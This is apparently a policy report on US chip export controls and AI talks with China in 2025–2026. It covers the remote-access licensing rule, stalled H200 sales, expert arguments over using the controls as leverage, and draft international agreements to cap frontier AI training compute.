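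The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them. If each performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they would take just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. The rule therefore affects companies that want to train the largest models, but not small customers.

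The rule also tries to make smuggling harder by requiring licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It took effect on 19 November. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that rented chips abroad supply 24 percent of China's AI computing power. Companies that already rent out large amounts of computing power have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or drop their Chinese customers.

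Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures earlier that week, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes an unusually warm welcome. According to the Chinese account, both sides promised more cooperation on AI. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

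American policy has leaned towards further restrictions since then. On 29 November the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said Washington would tighten its controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). Congressional committees expected to question Huang, who had by then returned to Nvidia, in the first week of December. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

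### Has Washington traded chips for limits on AI?

American officials say that export controls are not up for negotiation in their talks with China. That holds for the talks on AI, but Washington has eased several controls in trade bargaining. Rhodium Group distinguishes "foundational" controls, which are meant to hold back China's chip and AI development, from "transactional" ones, which the United States imposes to gain leverage and later withdraws. It classes as transactional the restrictions on chip-design software that Washington imposed in the spring of 2025 and soon lifted. The H20 ban is harder to classify because officials have described it both ways.

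The table lists what Washington eased and what it got, or said it expected, in return.

| Date | Restriction eased | Return |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Worldwide licensing of advanced chips | Nothing from China |
| July 2025 | Controls on chip-design software | Part of a settlement that covered rare earths |
| July 2025 | Ban on the H20 | Rare-earth magnets, according to Lutnick but not Bessent |
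| November 2025 | Blacklisting of companies half owned by listed ones | Suspension of China's new rare-earth controls |
| December 2025 | Ban on the H200 | A quarter of the revenue, and less demand for Chinese chips |

The last column contains no limits on AI, and the agreements on AI brought China no relief from chip controls. New restrictions followed the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons within three weeks and the September 2026 dialogue within two months. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude from this record that restricting minerals, unlike cooperating on AI, gets American controls lifted.

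The United States has not asked for much on AI either. According to the Los Angeles Times, Bessent planned to meet Vice Premier He Lifeng in Shenzhen to discuss safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and an emergency channel. None of these would limit how large a model China could train. The Trump administration has also opposed being bound by international controls on AI, so it would have trouble asking China to accept them.

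The chip controls are mostly a means of denying China the chips rather than sanctions. The November rule's stated aim is to prevent foreign actors from using American computing technology to threaten the United States, and no Chinese promise about AI would end the rule. As with CoCom's restrictions during the missile talks, Washington has never publicly offered to lift the chip controls in return for a limit.

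Observers on both sides describe the US policy similarly. Daniel Remler, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that Bessent wants to work with Beijing on AI risks but won't give up the chip controls to do so. He expected Chinese officials to raise the controls anyway, as they did in Geneva. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, said Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead, according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

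### Was the H200 worth anything to China?

A US offer of H200s in return for a limit on AI training could work only if the Chinese government wanted the chips. Sales so far give some reason to doubt that it does.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia hoped to begin deliveries by mid-February, starting with 40,000 to 80,000 chips. By May about ten companies had permission to buy H200s, but no chips had arrived, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped them. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that after the Shenzhen meeting Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" as China builds up its own chip industry.

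According to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November, chip companies applied to ship 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved about 879,000, roughly a quarter. Nvidia probably would not have applied on that scale unless it expected buyers. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, lists approvals for Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Didi, and reports that the committee's data still marked all of these orders as "not shipped".

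One explanation is that Chinese companies want the chips more than their government does. FDD mentions reports that Beijing would limit purchases of some approved chips and exclude them from subsidies. Chinese regulators had already discouraged companies from buying the H20. A bargain between governments depends on the value Beijing places on the chips, and that value could be close to zero even if Alibaba would gladly pay for them.

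Beijing's reluctance makes sense given the reasons American officials gave for the sales. Trump wanted to reduce demand for Chinese chips, and Lutnick, discussing the H20, had said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack". Nincic favours rewards that a country keeps needing, but a rival may refuse such rewards because it would then depend on a supplier that could cut them off.

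But American rules may also have held sales down. Nvidia said its licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes, and the 25 percent payment presumably made the chips more expensive or less profitable to sell. For most of this period, Chinese developers could also rent advanced chips in Malaysia or Singapore, probably including better ones than the H200, without importing anything. The November rule blocks much of this renting. If Chinese companies can no longer rent abroad and the Chinese government still doesn't let them buy H200s, it will be clearer that the government doesn't want the chips. That would be a fair test only if Nvidia resumed shipments, and Trump said on 20 November that he would accept selling China no chips at all.

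China might still accept other American technology despite weak demand for the H200. Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's computing power enough to rent a great deal of it abroad. Chipmaking equipment would let China produce more of its own chips and depend less on American ones, which is why it is the technology Washington is least willing to sell.

The H20 and H200 decisions may also have rewarded China's progress in chipmaking rather than its restraint. In a letter described in Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, Moolenaar cited media reports that Trump had approved the H200 partly because of claimed advances by Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. He objected that Huawei had made its gains with parts it obtained illegally through shell companies. If the United States allows more powerful chips to be exported whenever Chinese chips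 improve, as Rhodium Group warned after the H20 decision, Beijing has another reason to subsidise its chipmakers. This resembles the worry that rewarding states for giving up weapons programmes encourages others to start them, although China would be building its own chips in any case.

### The unwritten agreement on military AI

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported the following week that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That statement could cover military decisions but is much more general.

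Bessent described the agreement in more than one way. He first said in an interview that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If officers ordered an operation and then left an air-defence system to choose and fire at its own targets, they would satisfy the second version but break the first. Without a text, neither government can show which version it accepted.

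The leaders were able to put other promises in writing that day. They and President Putin of Russia published a declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi was also more precise than Bessent's account, because it covered one decision, the use of nuclear weapons, and both governments published it.

The oral agreement may still be useful if it leads to a more precise one. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect it, and apparently neither side had to give up any chips to reach it. But nobody has said how either government would check what the other's weapons do. Both armies could also accept the agreement easily if neither plans to let machines make major decisions anyway. The Atlantic Council's Kitsch Liao told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster, which suggests that a strict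 version would require more of China's military.

### Cause and timing

In November, Washington tightened its chip controls, and Xi then received Trump warmly and promised cooperation. This sequence does not prove that pressure works. Both governments had planned the summit in China long before the rule appeared, Xi had already agreed to the AI dialogue in September, and he had a trade truce to protect. However, one economist quoted in The Straits Times thinks Beijing wanted to stay on good terms with Trump to prevent further controls.

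It is just as hard to show that the controls have kept the two governments from agreeing on more. China complained about them in Geneva and again in November 2026, but it attended both meetings. So the controls have not prevented talks, at least talks with very modest aims. No comparable case shows whether China would have accepted actual limits if Washington had offered to relax the controls.

Most of the changes in American policy also had causes other than China's conduct on AI. Nvidia lobbied to sell the H20 in China, China's rare-earth controls threatened American factories, and the fight between Bessent and Lutnick delayed the remote-access rule until a scandal broke. Minerals, tariffs and Taiwan were on the agenda alongside chips. If China had restrained its AI companies during these months, outsiders would have struggled to tell which pressure or offer had led it to do so.

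The public record may also be incomplete. Governments sometimes test a bargain in private, as American and Iranian officials did in Oman. Trump says he discussed the H200 sales with Xi, but neither government has said that he asked for restraint on AI in return.

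## Expert arguments over chip controls as leverage

American experts disagree about what the United States can get from China by using its chip controls. Some want to tighten them until China has to accept limits on AI, and others would relax them in return for such limits. A third group wants to keep the controls out of the talks, either because it expects little from bargaining or because it thinks any agreement would be a mistake.

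### A wider lead as leverage

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council, makes the fullest case for pressure. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he recommends a dialogue confined to AI safety, combined with "maximum pressure", meaning export controls that close every loophole. He argues that China won't accept real limits as long as it thinks it can catch up. He thinks tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24, and that China would then fear American AI enough to want a deal that put even modest limits on American AI. He also expects China to keep the deal, because the United States could use its better models to catch cheating.

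McGuire would offer China American restraint instead of chips. The Soviet Union gained such restraint in the INF Treaty, but it bargained as a rough equal. Under McGuire's plan, the United States would limit itself when it is two years ahead and has the least to fear from China.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls for tighter chip controls in *2028* (2026), a policy paper of 14 May, and hopes for a US lead of 12 to 24 months. The paper argues that in a close race companies release products without enough safety testing and governments delay regulation, while a comfortable leader has room to be careful. That is plausible, but the paper names no limit that the United States would accept in exchange for Chinese ones. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers and would benefit commercially if they had fewer chips.

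Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a large lead makes AI safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he cites a theoretical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which extra competitors increase the danger at low levels of capability but reduce it at higher ones. Little evidence from real AI companies supports either that model or Anthropic's argument.

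McGuire's account of enforcement also lacks detail. He says nobody could verify China's promises today, but expects better American models to detect violations later. He doesn't explain how a model would find a training run inside a closed Chinese data centre.

Some evidence suggests that American progress helped restart the talks. The Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) traces the revival to April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. According to Domino Theory, Bessent said in May that the discussions would be different if China were the one far ahead. But McGuire himself says that China had long wanted a dialogue on AI safety, so agreeing to one was a small concession for Beijing.

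### How far China trails

McGuire's colleague Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, would consider trading the controls for a safety agreement. He told The Wire China that China was only six months behind. The table compares his estimate with others from May 2026.

| Estimate from | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mallaby, in The Wire China | Best models | 6 months |
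| McGuire | Best models | 8 months, or 18 to 24 with tighter controls |
| Anthropic | Best models | At least several months, or 12 to 24 with tighter controls |
| McGuire | Computing power produced in 2026 | China makes about 2 percent as much as US firms |
| Anthropic | Computing power produced in 2026 and 2027 | Huawei makes 4 percent as much as Nvidia, then 2 percent |
| Anthropic | Computing power available | The United States has 11 times as much, if it tightens controls |

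The estimates in months agree fairly well, given that nobody can say to within a few weeks when one country's models match another's. The hardware figures differ because they count different things. McGuire compares all Chinese production with all American firms' production, while Anthropic's percentages compare only Huawei with Nvidia, leaving out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The elevenfold figure, from a study Anthropic cites, compares the computing power each country could use, which for China presumably includes chips it has already imported.

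An elevenfold gap is consistent with the longer leads that McGuire and Anthropic predict. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, according to a paper cited in China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). At that rate, a country with an eleventh of its rival's computing power needs 18 to 21 months to reach its rival's current level. This assumes both countries use their chips equally well and devote the same share of them to their largest models.

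The actual gap in May was much smaller. Anthropic blames this on smuggling, rented data centres abroad and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* says that scarcity also pushed Chinese researchers to use their chips more efficiently. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further, arguing that controls on hardware alone will largely fail to slow China because hardware no longer determines what AI a country can build.

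If Anthropic is right, closing the loopholes should widen the gap considerably. The November rule on renting chips abroad is a partial test. If China's lag stayed at six to eight months through 2027, that would count against McGuire, unless Chinese developers had compensated through smuggling or distillation.

### Whether China can do without American chips

A student essay in China Focus applies the political scientist William Norris's three conditions for economic leverage. The target must need the good more than the sender needs the sale and have no easy substitute, and the demand must not involve an interest the target considers vital. The essay concludes that American tariffs and export controls have met none of these conditions.

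The second condition looks closer to being met for advanced chips. Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, according to Transformer. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China.

Accounts of DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, conflict. Zhang (2026), in a commentary for the University of Technology Sydney, treats it as part of Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency, including Chinese chips. But Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips.

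Nobody has a good estimate of how long this dependence will last. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) mentions five to ten years for the West's hold on key inputs such as chips and chipmaking tools, but it also discloses that Claude largely wrote that part, so the figure needs checking against the estimates behind it. Ding warns that controls may speed up China's development of its own advanced chips. Anthropic sees little sign that Chinese chipmakers will challenge American ones, and notes that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls.

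Huawei's output can grow even as its share falls. If Nvidia's output triples between 2026 and 2027 while Huawei's share drops from 4 to 2 percent, Huawei's output still rises by half. That is far too little to catch up, but each year China's own chips bring it closer to any fixed compute threshold. American chips could therefore lose value as leverage for such a limit even while the American lead grows.

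### Trading chips for a safety agreement

Mallaby supported the controls in 2023 and now thinks they have failed. He wouldn't lift them unilaterally, but he would consider loosening them as a "sweetener" for an agreement. Under the agreement, both governments would review powerful models before release and stop developers from publishing the weights, the files that let anyone run a model. He changed his mind partly because of eight days in China, where he had about 30 conversations about AI and people raised safety unprompted. But his translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but speed.

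A six-month lag doesn't measure what the controls achieve, because without them China might be level or ahead. If the controls do little to slow China, lifting them should be worth little to China, so an offer to lift them would be a weak incentive. Mallaby could answer that companies also need chips to serve customers, so China could gain a good deal from extra chips even if its best models came out no sooner. Transformer quotes a 2025 report in The Economist that called the shortage of chips for serving customers the bottleneck for China's AI industry.

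Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment also sees growing Chinese interest in safety. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he points to the Shanghai AI Lab, which has developed its own tests for extreme risks. But he rejects any exchange of chips for safety commitments. The main reason, given by McGuire, is that Washington would be gambling its security on China's goodwill. China would keep the chips, and the United States would have to go on checking whether China was honouring its promise. Delivering the chips in instalments would reduce this risk but not remove it.

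### Whether tighter controls damage the talks

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA Group, thinks tighter controls will make safety talks harder. In a post quoted by Domino Theory, he objects that Anthropic doesn't explain how deeper cooperation would survive the diplomatic damage. He expects more trouble if Washington publicly attributes Chinese progress to loopholes and illicit copying.

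Chinese reactions support him, at least in tone. A research centre at Fudan University describes the American measures against distillation as a new round of technology controls that reveals unease about Chinese progress. After the November rule, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the commerce ministry said the rule went against understandings between the two leaders. In May, when Xi said he and Trump had agreed on a relationship of "constructive strategic stability", Sinocism's *Trump meets Xi* pointed out that Beijing could present any later technology controls as a violation of that agreement.

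But the commerce ministry also asked for consultation, and the summit went ahead. Triolo's warning is about deeper cooperation, and there has been too little cooperation of that kind to test his warning.

Ding raises a more practical problem with the controls. Governments may one day use devices built into chips to check compliance with limits on AI. Washington would find this harder to arrange if the controls had led China to build its data centres entirely with its own chips.

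MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the talks and drop bargaining altogether. Experts from the two governments would exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, and neither government would make its precautions depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which each government endorsed a restraint it already favoured. The Carnegie Endowment makes a similar case for sharing some safety research, arguing that the United States would want even adversaries to adopt a technique that made models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

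This approach requires no promise from Washington about chips, so it could continue through almost any change in the controls. But it covers only the precautions each country would take anyway. A country that stops at a compute threshold falls behind if its rival keeps going, so it has good reason to insist on something in return. Keeping the subjects apart may also be difficult. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the September dialogue on AI alongside the two governments' economic and trade consultations.

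### Does China want limits on AI?

McGuire says China distrusts arms control. He reports that leading Chinese military strategists call it a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They also think Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. The INF Treaty, which former American negotiators remember as a success, may therefore look like a warning in Beijing. McGuire adds that China never experienced anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which he thinks made American and Soviet leaders take the danger seriously.

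Dodge and Hochberg claim the opposite, that China strongly favours arms control for AI. They think Beijing wants to slow its rivals because China is behind, and that it expects to cheat while American companies obey the law. They therefore reject any agreement and want Washington to deny China the technology as broadly as possible.

Which of them is right probably depends on the kind of limit. A common ceiling on training would stop the United States first and let China catch up, so Beijing might well want one. Beijing would probably refuse a freeze at each country's present level, because it would make the American lead permanent. McGuire's doubts about Chinese consent therefore apply mainly to a freeze, since the United States would be the more reluctant party under a common ceiling.

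Dodge and Hochberg also say that inspections and ceilings cannot work for computing power, yet they want strict controls on chips and cloud services. To enforce those controls, Washington would have to know where the chips are and who is using them. It would need much of the same information to check a limit on training, though inspecting sites inside China would still require Beijing's consent.

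Chinese public statements suggest some conditional interest in limits. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that Xi called for human control of AI before the Shenzhen meeting. It also describes a post by the state broadcaster CCTV that many observers read as China's terms for the September talks. The terms were to separate genuine security threats from technological competition and to make any rules bind American companies too. CCTV also suggested that Washington investigate its own companies and subject them to outside audits.

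Neither condition requires chips outright, though the first would give Beijing grounds to dismiss the chip controls as mere competition. The second requires American restraint, which is also what McGuire would eventually offer. The post came from a broadcaster and isn't a government offer, but it suggests that China might want something besides chips. The same month, Bessent said the United States couldn't pause AI development because the Chinese wouldn't, so each side was treating the other's conduct as the obstacle.

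### Keeping a lead and bargaining with it

If the United States restricts chips to stay ahead permanently, it cannot credibly promise to lift the restrictions, because lifting them would defeat their purpose. China would then have no reason to accept limits on AI training in exchange for relief. To use the controls as leverage, Washington has to be willing to lift them and accept a smaller lead. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls these two aims "control" and "leverage" and adds a third, "promotion", which means selling American technology widely. The H200 decision served promotion, but it gave away a concession that Washington might have traded.

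McGuire avoids the conflict by never offering to lift the controls, and Dodge and Hochberg avoid it by rejecting agreements. Mallaby accepts that the American lead might shrink. It is less clear how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would resolve it. He defended the controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. According to The Decoder, he presented cooperation in a June 2026 essay mainly as an alliance of democracies that uses export controls against autocracies. In September his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for industry coordination on the speed of AI development and for global cooperation. A slowdown that includes China would require a decision about whether China may catch up in the meantime.

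The value of a lead also depends on how soon AI will transform economies and armies. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argued in February that strict controls make sense mainly if AI far beyond human ability is close, and that progress had levelled off. The second claim looks much weaker given what Mythos could do two months later. Ding makes a stronger version of the argument. He thinks armies and economies will take a decade or more to absorb AI, as they did with electricity, so a lead of some months matters less and the long-term drawbacks of the controls matter more. Anyone who shares his view should be more willing to trade the controls away.

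Washington could also keep some controls and trade others. Rhodium Group's distinction between foundational and transactional controls suggests this approach, as does the Trump administration's practice. Domino Theory notes that the administration allowed sales of the H200 but did not agree to loosen controls on more advanced designs such as Nvidia's B30A. Publishing a list of which controls are tradable in advance would make an American offer easier to believe, because China would know which controls could be lifted if it complied and which would stay.

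Chips are difficult to use as leverage because Washington is most willing to trade the ones China values least, as the weak demand for the H200 suggests. They are also awkward to deliver in stages, since Washington can stop future shipments but cannot take back chips already delivered.

Rented computing power might suit a staged agreement better. The supplier can see how much each customer uses and can cut it off at any time, so China would still have something to lose after the last step. In return for a limit on training, Washington could grant the licences that the November rule requires. But Beijing might be as wary of depending on rented chips as it is of depending on the H200.

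## Draft agreements to limit frontier AI training

A government that wanted to offer chips in exchange for a limit on AI training would first have to define the limit and find a way to verify compliance. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) attempt both in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty of 15 articles. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades. They acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign, and that the United States would give up its lead in AI under the treaty.

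### What the draft would ban

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. Each member would control AI training within its borders according to how much computation each training run uses.

| Computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of a model that existed before the treaty | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors both approve and the developer uses only listed methods |
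| Below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. The threshold in the EU's AI Act is ten times that amount. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because better methods keep getting more out of the same computation. People could keep using existing models.

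Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The American rule of November 2026 on rented chips starts at about 47 times the computing power of 16 H100s. Companies would still own their chips, though some would have to move small clusters into larger data centres and use them remotely. The treaty would also restrict research into cheaper training methods, because these would let developers build more dangerous models without passing the threshold.

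### Rewards for members and pressure on outsiders

Members could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval, while sales to outsiders would face a presumption of denial. Scher and colleagues present this access as a positive incentive to join. They also mention security and the use of AI infrastructure as possible benefits, but don't specify who would protect whom or how much computing power a new member would get, so a government deciding whether to join would find it hard to estimate the reward.

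The rules for chipmaking equipment are stricter. The United States and China would both have to approve every transfer, even between members, because a chip is useful for only a few years but a factory can keep making chips for much longer. Otherwise, a state might join, build up its own chip industry and leave.

The coalition would deny AI chips to non-members and control their purchases of other advanced chips, including smartphone processors. Non-members could still rent monitored computing power inside member states, unless the coalition stopped that too. If these measures were not enough, members could impose economic sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans.

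Because every member gets the same access to chips, a state gains nothing extra by starting a dangerous project first. Petrovics made a similar point about nuclear cooperation. The coalition might find equal access hard to maintain, because a holdout with a large data centre could ask for more than the standard terms, and the coalition would have a good reason to agree.

None of this gives the United States or China much reason to sign. They already have chips, and from signing each would instead gain the other's restraint, as in the INF Treaty.

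### Enforcement, including force

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the coalition by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had broken the rules, much as Russia could veto Security Council action over Ukraine. The draft partly offsets this by giving both countries all the information the coalition's technical staff collect and letting each gather its own intelligence.

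The draft treaty also allows a member to take "Protective Actions" alone if there is credible evidence that any state, inside or outside the treaty, is developing superintelligence or is about to. These actions include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, members should first try sanctions and go to the Security Council. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

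The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives the target of an attack some assurances. The attacker must publish the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the attack to change a government or take territory. Saddam Hussein had no such promise. But the draft presumes that unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a government that trained its own version of DeepSeek-V3 could in principle become a target. A government that had stopped training might also struggle to prove it.

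Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025 as precedents. They add that a precedent shows only that states can take a measure, not that it will work. These two are discouraging, since inspectors stayed out of Iraq for years after the bombing and lost track of enriched uranium in Iran after the strikes. The files that make up an AI model would be much easier to hide than uranium.

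To leave the treaty, a member would have to give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, send its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad or make them unusable. This discourages states from joining to get chips and then leaving, but it may also discourage cautious states from joining. It is unclear who could make the United States or China give up its chips. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences.

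### From a declaration to a ban

In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe six stages by which governments might reach such a treaty, which they call a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The appendix does not cover how easily a government could reverse each stage, so the last column of the table is this report's own assessment.

| Stage | Main steps | Could a government reverse them? |
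|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial transparency | The American and Chinese leaders rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries track chips and research, publish limited data and study verification. Interested governments begin talks and fund safety research. | Yes, except for information already shared |
| 2. Communication | Senior officials get secure channels. The two countries exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and announce large training runs and deployments in advance. Other states make voluntary disclosures, and governments pool some AI resources. | Yes, but the other side keeps what it has learned |
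| 3. Commitments | The two countries lead negotiations on the training ban and the rules for chips and research, and test ways to check how chips are used. More states make safety commitments and invest in shared research facilities. | Mostly |
| 4. The treaty | Members put the full agreement into effect. | Yes, while the chips still exist and nobody else can disable them |
| 5. Preparation | Members work on making superintelligence safe, on its social and economic effects, and on emergency response. They adapt the treaty as conditions change. | Members can stop work, but published results remain |
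| 6. Superintelligence | The world applies the solutions found in the fifth stage and keeps the safety arrangements running. | Probably not |

The AI dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resemble parts of the first two stages.

Unlike in the staged North Korean and Iranian deals, neither country's next step in the scenario depends on what the other has just done. The early stages offer little in return for cooperation apart from information and some pooled resources. Nearly all the demanding obligations come in the fourth stage, so a government could complete the first three without showing whether it would accept a ban.

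The rules for gathering the chips are more gradual. Monitoring would cover clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, above 1,000 by the tenth day and above 100 by the hundredth. The smallest covered clusters could take two years. This schedule conflicts with the treaty text, which gives members 120 days to find and consolidate them all, so a government could follow the appendix and still miss the deadline.

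### Chips in return for safety rules

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a Secure Chips Agreement with a more modest aim than Scher and colleagues' ban. Frontier training would continue, but developers would face extra safety rules above a threshold, currently 10^26 FLOP, which is a hundred times the limit in the ban. States could import large quantities of the best chips only if they complied with the safeguards of an international AI agency. Belfield borrows this condition from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which members may export nuclear material only to states that accept inspection.

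The agreement would develop in four phases. Supplier states would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its transfers. They would then audit the companies that handle the chips, and after that require security features in the chips, such as location checks. In the last phase, they would start withholding chips from states that had not joined the agency.

Belfield thinks the supply of chips gives these states unusual leverage. Many steps in chipmaking involve only one to three companies, while each type of equipment covered by nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Chips are also hard to stockpile because new generations soon make the old ones uncompetitive, so a country that loses access falls behind.

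That last argument applies better to a race than to a ban. Ten thousand H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, and will be just as fast in three years if they still work. A state that wants to break a fixed limit doesn't need the newest chips. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the threat to withhold future supplies would therefore do less to stop a state that already had a large stock of chips.

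Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries, and that countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. The agency would probably begin with American allies but not China. But unlike current American controls, the agreement would give China a way to earn access to chips.

Other designs change the reward or the penalty. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal of 2024 combines domestic safety rules and limits on the spread of chips with a commitment to share the benefits of AI. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body certify whole jurisdictions, and that members refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified jurisdictions. An import ban could hurt a country that makes its own chips, whereas denying it foreign chips might not. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks,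 Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely more on deterrence. They expect states to sabotage a rival's project if it threatens to give the rival dominance, and think the threat of sabotage can discourage such projects.

### Rewards and penalties in a race

Safety rules can slow the developers who follow them. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a technology race in which the winner gains much more than the others, which tempts participants to cut corners on safety. In the model, punishment slows unsafe participants under some conditions, but under others it amounts to over-regulation and reduces innovation. In several scenarios, rewarding participants who follow safety measures speeds up development while keeping it safe.

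Suppose, for example, that two developers are racing to finish 12 units of work each. The careful one completes 1 unit a month and the careless one 1.5, so the careless one wins after 8 months. A penalty that slows the careless developer to 0.8 units a month lets the careful one win after 12 months, but if the precautions were unnecessary, the four-month delay gained nothing. A reward that raises the careful developer's speed to 1.6 units a month lets it win after 7.5 months, with no delay.

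Extra computing power for compliant developers would be a reward of this kind, so the result is useful for Belfield's design. It is of little use for the design by Scher and colleagues, who believe that nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely. If they are right, speeding up even the most careful developer would only bring the danger sooner. Someone must also be able to tell which developers are careful, and developers would have a strong incentive to exaggerate how careful they are.

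### When the limits would end

Governments may be more willing to accept a limit if they know how it will end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares conditions for raising or ending a limit on training. The most important criterion is accuracy, or whether a condition tracks the actual risk. The other criteria are how much freedom the condition leaves governments, how easily they can verify it, and whether earlier treaties have successfully used something similar. The table gives Finke's ratings for five conditions.

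| Condition | Accuracy | Freedom for governments | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No harmful AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety research and social preparation | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

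Some of these conditions are also open to manipulation. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause AI incidents on purpose, and a country whose membership in the global project was essential could delay the agreement's end by staying out.

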